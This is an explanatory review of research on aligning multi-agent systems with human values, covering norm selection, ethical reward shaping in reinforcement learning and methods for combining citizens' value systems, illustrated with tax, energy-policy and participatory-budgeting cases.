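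In the tax society, the equality norms raise the equality score by 0.61, and the tax rates account for 0.50 of that. For fairness, the tax rates contribute only 0.19, while redistribution, detection and fines contribute between 0.42 and 0.46 each. Tax collection has a Shapley value of 0.00 when the aim is the product of equality and fairness. This does not necessarily mean it is useless, because a norm can help in some combinations and do harm in others, and the effects may cancel out.

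The other tool measures the compatibility of values. Two values are compatible to degree d under a set of norms if both have an alignment of at least d. Under the equality norms the degree is −0.28, and in a sample run most of the evaders became the richest people in the society. Under the fairness norms it is 0.60, because taxing the rich to punish evaders also narrows the gap in wealth. The highest degree the search found is 0.74, shown in the last row of the table. Compatibility therefore depends on the norms, and if a government found equality and fairness in conflict, the cause might only be its tax rates.

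### Would people behave as the simulation assumes?

The agents in the tax society never react to the norms. None of them works less, moves away or hides money, even when the tax on the second-richest group reaches 72% of wealth at every step. The 190 honest agents always pay, and the ten evaders never pay willingly.

This matters a lot for the results. If the fine is a percentage of the tax owed, as seems to be the intention, an evader under the equality norms pays on average 0.44 × 1.61, or about 71% of the tax. Even with the maximum detection rate of 50% and the maximum fine of 100%, the average payment equals the tax. Taxpayers who reasoned like the self-interested delivery driver would never expect to lose by evading, and would usually expect to gain.

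Montes and Sierra reply that fixed behaviour is a simplification in the example. Their method can also handle agents that decide for themselves whether to comply, and they expect the best norms to depend on how those agents reason. They compare their method with the 2016 article that Cerquides co-wrote, whose normative Markov decision processes could supply such agents. The designer would still need evidence that the agents resemble the people the norms will govern. The search also gets harder as the number of adjustable norms grows, and Montes and Sierra warn that it may require too much computation for very complex models.

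Norm selection avoids simulation, but it doesn't model disobedience. Although its costs can include enforcement, it gives a speed limit the same safety score whether or not drivers obey it.

### Changing what agents learn to want

A designer who controls the agents can make them less dependent on enforcement. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward. Rodríguez-Soto and others add a second, ethical reward to the agent's own, for a total of R₀ + wRₑ, and look for the smallest weight w at which ethical behaviour becomes the best policy. If speeding gives a driverless van a reward of 10 and an ethical penalty of 1, any weight above 10 makes speeding a net loss, so the van's best policy is never to put a child at risk to save delivery time.

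In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2025), Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues applied the idea to five agents that gather apples and need 15 each to survive. Two are efficient, while the other three often lose the apples they pick. Agents can put apples in a donation box or take them out. An agent that donates loses 1 of its own reward, but gets an ethical reward of 0.7 if it already has enough to survive. An agent that takes apples without justification gets an ethical penalty of 1.

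The researchers trained the agents once with an ethical weight, w, of 0 and once with a weight of 10, high enough to make them generous. For one efficient agent, the individual reward was −125.33 and the ethical reward −0.28 when it was selfish, compared with −164.65 and 15.33 when it was generous. Generosity gives the higher total when −164.65 + 15.33w exceeds −125.33 − 0.28w, or w is above about 2.5. The researchers then retrained all five agents with a weight of 2.6. With no ethical weight, the five agents never all survived. At 2.6, they all survived in every simulation, and they took no unethical action in 1,000 simulations of 500 steps. The survival rate is the more convincing result, since the agents were rewarded for donating and not for keeping others alive.

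These results come without a guarantee. An earlier version of the method, from 2023, has a proof that all the agents will learn ethical behaviour, but only under strict assumptions. Every agent must see the whole environment and have a best behaviour that doesn't depend on what the others do, and the learning algorithm must be certain to find that behaviour. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues point out that large environments rarely meet these conditions. Their agents see only a 9 × 9 area and learn with neural networks, and the researchers know of no neural-network learning algorithm that is certain to find the best behaviour.

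*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for an agent with several moral values. The method combines linear programming with reinforcement learning to design the environment. In the paper's example, a self-driving car learns to respect safety, comfort and achievement (reaching its own goal), and how it drives depends on how the designer ranks the three. Such a guarantee is only as good as the ethical rewards. If the reward for safety left out cyclists, a car could provably learn to maximise it and still endanger them.

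Reward design also requires control over how the agents learn. A town might demand that control over a company's driverless vans, but it has none over human drivers or software that somebody else has trained. Montes and Sierra give this as a reason for working with norms, which a platform can impose without access to how its users' agents work internally.

### When people keep breaking the rules

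In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), none of whom is at IIIA, propose that systems of people and software should be able to detect and correct mismatches between their norms and their members' values. For example, if most drivers ignore a 30 km/h limit, the council can enforce it more strictly or ask whether it still reflects what residents want. They say that a system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms and its members' values align, and they expect any equilibrium to be temporary because members come and go and their values change.

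People may obey a norm only because they fear a sanction, so high compliance doesn't prove equilibrium. A pattern of violations or complaints suggests that a norm has lost support, though a single violation may mean nothing. Ajmeri and colleagues want organisations to use this information to revise their norms, and individuals to reconsider their values when these repeatedly conflict with the rules. They don't aim for perfect agreement, and note that some disobedience may be desirable.

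The proposal is a research agenda with six open challenges and no experiments. One challenge is finding a common way to represent norms and values. Another is deciding how fast norms should change, since they become irrelevant if they change too slowly, and people struggle to coordinate if they change too quickly. For example, drivers would soon lose track of the speed limit if a council adjusted it every week in response to the latest violations.

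## How different people's values are combined into one decision

Norm selection and norm synthesis both start from a value system, but each resident of a town has their own. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to combine these systems in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, and Lera-Leri and colleagues extended it in their 2024 paper on decision support. Three of the 2024 paper's eight authors work at IIIA, but Cerquides is not an author.

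Their method allows people to differ in how much weight they give a value and in how they interpret it. The parent and the delivery driver, for example, give safety different weights. For differences in interpretation, the paper gives the example that Western cultures see wearing black to a funeral as respectful, whereas Asian cultures favour white, so two mourners could both put respect first and still disagree about what to wear. The method represents preferences among values as ranks or as grades from 0 to 1, and interpretations as a score for each pairing of an action with a value, for instance from −1 to 1. It then combines the preferences and the interpretations separately, assuming that everybody judges the same values and actions.

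### What the method minimises

For each number, the method looks for a consensus close to everybody's answer. If person i answers tᵢ and has influence wᵢ, the consensus x is the number that minimises

[Σᵢ wᵢ × |tᵢ − x|ᵖ]^(1/p)

When there are several numbers, the sum includes all of them. The parameter p, which is at least 1, sets how heavily large disagreements count. One disagreement of 1 counts as much as ten disagreements of 0.1 when p = 1, and as much as a hundred disagreements of 0.1 when p = 2. As p goes to infinity, only the largest disagreement matters.

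Suppose five residents with equal influence assign weights of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 to freedom of movement, and let x be the collective weight. At p = 1, the total disagreement is 4x + (1 − x) = 1 + 3x, which is lowest at x = 0. At p = 2, the method minimises 4x² + (1 − x)², which gives the mean, 0.2. As p goes to infinity, the collective weight approaches 0.5, halfway between the extremes.

| p | Consensus | Gap for each of the four | Gap for the dissenter | Average gap |
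|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At p = 1, the four get exactly what they want and the dissenter has no effect. At p = 2, the dissenter shifts the result slightly. At p = ∞, nobody is more than 0.5 from the consensus, but the four have to move a long way to accommodate the dissenter, and four thousand people would have to move just as far. The influence weights wᵢ also have no effect at p = ∞.

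Lera-Leri and colleagues follow earlier work in calling p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and p = ∞ egalitarian, because it minimises the disagreement of the person furthest from the consensus. That person need not be poor or badly treated.

A high p also lets people gain by exaggerating. If the dissenter really wanted 0.6, an honest answer would give a consensus of 0.3 at p = ∞, and claiming to want 1 would raise it to 0.5. At p = 1, exaggerating would not change the consensus, because it is the median.

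### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

In April and May 2020, the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân used an online consultation, called a Participatory Value Evaluation, to ask its residents what mattered to them in future energy policy (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024, *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*). The 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six options, which included letting the municipality take the lead, leaving residents to generate their own energy and waiting for the market. Of them, 876 also gave at least one written reason. The survey's designers found five main values in these reasons: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

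Points alone don't show someone's values, since one person may want solar panels for the climate and another to save money. The researchers therefore start with a table of the values relevant to each option and correct it for each participant. If a participant gives points to energy storage and cites cooperation as the reason, but the table doesn't link the two, the program adds that link and deletes the one between storage and cost-effectiveness. It then scores each value by adding up the points of the options linked to it. Suppose a participant gives the first four options 30, 40, 10 and 20 points. If all four are linked to cost-effectiveness but only the first two to self-determination, cost-effectiveness scores 100 and self-determination ranks lower with 70. Liscio and colleagues compared such estimates with human evaluators' judgements and found that these corrections improved the estimates.

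Lera-Leri and colleagues combined 795 value systems estimated in this way. The consensus positions, where 1 is the top rank and 5 the bottom, were:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

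The egalitarian answer is a five-way tie between the values. Every value is ranked first by some participants and last by others, so the halfway point is always third place.

The results for the interpretations were worse. At p = 1, the consensus links no value to any option, because fewer than half of the participants made any given link. The most common link, between leadership and the municipality taking the lead, was made by 45.2%. At p = ∞, every link gets 0.5, because at least one participant made it and at least one didn't. An official could not learn from either consensus which options serve which values. Only a p between these extremes preserves the difference between a link that 45% of people make and one that 1% make.

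Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ cut the largest gap between a participant's ranking and the consensus from three places to two, and raised the average gap by 8%. That seems a fair trade-off. For the interpretations, the largest gap fell from 1 to 0.5, but the average gap rose from about 0.09 to 0.5.

### Religion and permissiveness in 34 countries

The second case uses the European Values Study and treats each of 34 countries as one person with two values, religiosity and permissiveness. The share of respondents who call religion important in their lives is the country's preference for religiosity, and the remainder is its preference for permissiveness. This measure is crude, since many people are neither religious nor permissive. Lera-Leri and colleagues present the case as a simplified illustration. The interpretations come from what religious and non-religious respondents think of divorce and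 of homosexual couples as parents.

The last two columns below combine the population-weighted preferences and interpretations into one score per action, in the same way as the parent's score for the speed limit:

| p | Preference for religiosity, countries equal | Preference for religiosity, weighted by population | Score for homosexual couples as parents | Score for divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
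| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.07 | 0.22 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.12 | 0.08 |

With population weights and p = 1, large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain tip the consensus towards permissiveness. The consensus switches to religiosity between p = 2 and p = 3. At p = ∞, population has no effect, and the consensus is 0.58, the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22). The other 32 countries could hold any views between those two without changing the consensus.

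The choice of p alone turns mild approval of homosexual couples as parents into mild disapproval. The minority that the egalitarian rule protects here is the country with the most unusual opinions. Protecting it works against homosexual couples, even though people often justify egalitarian rules as a protection for minorities.

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to find the value of p at which the consensus becomes closer to the egalitarian result than to the utilitarian one. This transition point was near p = 3 for the energy data and between 2 and 3 for the European data, so the same p can produce a consensus closer to the utilitarian result in one survey and closer to the egalitarian result in another. The researchers also recommend checking how the average and largest gaps change with p. Decision-makers will then know the effect of each p, but they still have to decide whose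 disagreement matters more.

### From values to a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on them, and the city usually funds the most popular until the money runs out. In *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023) add a second aim, alignment with the government's value system, which they infer from its spending. They do not aggregate citizens' values, and they argue that elected representatives can speak for the many residents who don't take part.

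Each value's weight is its share of the relevant spending. In Barcelona, social welfare has a weight of 0.195 and sport 0.014. A project's alignment is the total weight of the values it promotes. A plan to renew the greenery and a children's area in the Sants district promotes ecology (0.119) and equality (0.190), so its alignment is 0.309.

A program then lists the affordable sets of projects for which votes can't be increased without reducing alignment, or vice versa. Two rules from bargaining theory each pick a compromise from this list. The Nash rule picks the set with the highest product of votes and alignment. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks the set where votes and alignment are closest to reaching the same share of their respective maximums.

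Serramia and colleagues tested the rules on Barcelona's 2020–2023 process, in which about 40,000 people took part and ten districts shared €30 million, and on Warsaw's 2021 budget. The results for Sants were:

| Selection | Share of maximum votes | Share of maximum alignment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the city chose | 60.4% | 24% | 0.14 |
| Most votes | 100% | 86.6% | 0.87 |
| Nash rule | 98.2% | 90.5% | 0.89 |
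| Kalai-Smorodinsky rule | 90.1% | 95.2% | 0.86 |
| Highest alignment | 85.9% | 100% | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement on the city's choice comes from picking the set of projects with the most total votes within the budget, not from considering values. The city funded projects in order of votes, and the top four used up most of the money, leaving room for only one more, which cost €70,000. The set with the most votes contains eleven projects. Taking values into account through the Nash rule changed only one of them, replacing a "superblock" with a pedestrianisation scheme.

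Across Barcelona's districts, the Nash rule kept an average of 98.3% of the maximum votes and 96.6% of the maximum alignment. In Warsaw the figures were 97.3% and 96.5%. The compromise lost little on either measure because the voters' favourites already fitted the governments' priorities fairly well. It would lose more in a city where they didn't.

The alignment score also does not account for a project's size. Redeveloping a square for €1.3 million and pedestrianising a street for €200,000 both score 0.195, so the method favours many small projects, and residents could raise a project's score by splitting it in two. Serramia and colleagues assume that the city has already merged any proposals that belong together. Spending is also a doubtful guide to values. Healthcare gets a lower weight than sport in Barcelona, but this may only be because another level of government pays for the hospitals.

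Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, propose using an aggregate of all citizens' values to correct for low turnout. In Paris, 137,622 people voted in the 2023 process, about 6.5% of residents, and studies have found that low participation favours wealthier citizens. *Finding Our Moral Values* cites the Barcelona and Warsaw results as evidence that the compromise satisfies non-voters too, but those experiments included no data on what non-voters value.

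### Who chooses p?

In all of this, an official or a system designer picks p. Trevorrow and Ajmeri object in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems* that this lets one authority's moral outlook shape the result, and propose deriving p from the views of the people concerned. They tried this on the European Social Survey, again treating countries as individuals. The values were tradition and enjoyment, and the decision was whether to support an EU-wide social benefit scheme. They counted respondents as egalitarian if they agreed that a fair society should have only small differences in living standards, and as utilitarian if they disagreed.

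The method combines these answers repeatedly, raising p from 1 in steps of 0.1 until the result barely changes. It then averages the results and picks the p whose result is closest to that average, which in this case was p = 2.5. Each country's vote went to the consensus closest to its own value system. The consensus at p = 2.5 received ten votes, the one at the transition point (p = 2.2) received seven, and the one at p = 1 received four.

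This is weak evidence for the method. The two leading consensuses were almost identical, with weights on tradition of 0.36 and 0.35, and the typical country was closer to the one at the transition point. Trevorrow and Ajmeri also tested eight artificial sets of opinions about principles, and the transition point won more votes in seven of them.

The step that selects p is also questionable. If every country gave the same strongly egalitarian answer, every p would produce that answer, so there would be no basis for selecting a high one. Someone who wants small differences in income may also still think the majority's values should prevail in public decisions. Trevorrow and Ajmeri assume that people answer sincerely, but acknowledge that someone in a minority could pretend to be egalitarian to gain influence.

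### One consensus or several?

Even a well-chosen p may produce a value system that nobody holds, like the 0.5 in the five-person example. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) lets people form groups instead, each with its own consensus. Everybody states a value system and how far they are willing to move from it. A program gradually shifts each person's numbers towards those of their neighbours in a network, while also pulling them back towards the original ones. It cuts the link between two people when the gap exceeds what either will accept. Those who remain connected end up with the same value system.

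The penalty for moving away from a person's own weight is larger for values they care about more. If they give a value weight ω, a shift of d has a penalty of (d / (1 − ω))². Moving the parent's safety weight of 0.7 by 0.1 has a penalty of 0.11, while the same shift from the driver's 0.3 has a penalty of only 0.02.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied this to the same two surveys, with 876 participants in the energy case. They set the tolerance at different points in the range of distances between people. The widest tolerance gave one group, the median gave eight and the strictest gave 45. With eight groups, the average distance between the value weights of people in the same group was 0.08, compared with 0.25 for everybody together. In the European data, using two groups reduced this distance from 0.33 to 0.16. One group was mainly Eastern European countries, with Italy and Portugal,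 and the other was mainly Western European countries.

They also used the cost formula above to compare satisfaction under the group method with the regression method's results. At stricter tolerances, more energy participants had high satisfaction with their group's value weights and fewer had very low satisfaction. For interpretations, the egalitarian regression's scores fell in a narrow range, from −12.33 to −8, where 0 is perfect, but most participants did better under the group method. They show these gains as distributions and don't give an overall percentage.

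Dividing people into groups was bound to increase satisfaction somewhat, because people are closer to a consensus when they don't have to share it with those who disagree. If everyone were in a group of one, satisfaction would be perfect, but people would not have agreed on anything. At the strictest tolerance, the energy participants outside the one large group came close to this, because many of their groups had only one member.

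Several agreements are useful when a government can act differently in different places, as the researchers suggest for areas of the municipality, but less so when one decision applies to everybody. For example, becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands was the favourite option of one of the eight groups and the last choice of another, and the municipality has to choose whether to do it. For future work, Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest finding a consensus within each community and then combining the results, which would again require choosing p.

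### Matching the method to the decision

In a position paper without experiments, Abia Alonso and colleagues argue that the right method depends on the decision. They recommend p = 1 when turnout is high and representative, and p = ∞ when a minority needs special care, as when deciding whether to replace stairs with ramps. For a budget vote in which poorer residents are under-represented, they suggest a value of p in between.

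The last two recommendations assume that the people in need also have unusual values. A wheelchair user may rank values much as the neighbours do, and then p = ∞ gives them no extra help. Raising p also doesn't account for people who never answered the survey. If poorer residents answered but are underrepresented, giving each of them a larger influence weight would correct this more directly, as long as p is low enough for the weights to matter.

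They also advise checking that people mean roughly the same thing by a value before combining their interpretations. Some people associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun, and an average of the two views may represent neither group. One remedy is to treat "public security" and "personal security" as separate values, so that the disagreement is about priorities.

Their main proposal is minimal decision divergence, which selects the consensus whose decisions differ least from those that each person's own value system would lead to. This could matter for the speed limit. With scores of +0.6 for safety and −0.4 for freedom of movement, anyone who gives safety a weight above 0.4 supports the limit. Suppose five residents give safety weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean is 0.54, so the consensus at p = 2 supports a limit that three of the five oppose. Minimal decision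 divergence would reject the limit, but it would also ignore how strongly the other two feel, which the mean takes into account.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues present their tolerance limits as a way to apply this principle, but the limits restrict how much people's values can differ, and a small difference can still reverse a decision. Residents with safety weights of 0.39 and 0.41 would easily end up in the same group, yet they disagree about the speed limit.

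A town without the data for any of these methods could ask a panel of citizens to discuss their values and draft a shared value system. Abia Alonso and colleagues point out that discussion can produce voluntary compromises and clear up differences over what a value means. But it takes longer, may lead to groupthink or polarisation, and can give a different answer when repeated with the same people.
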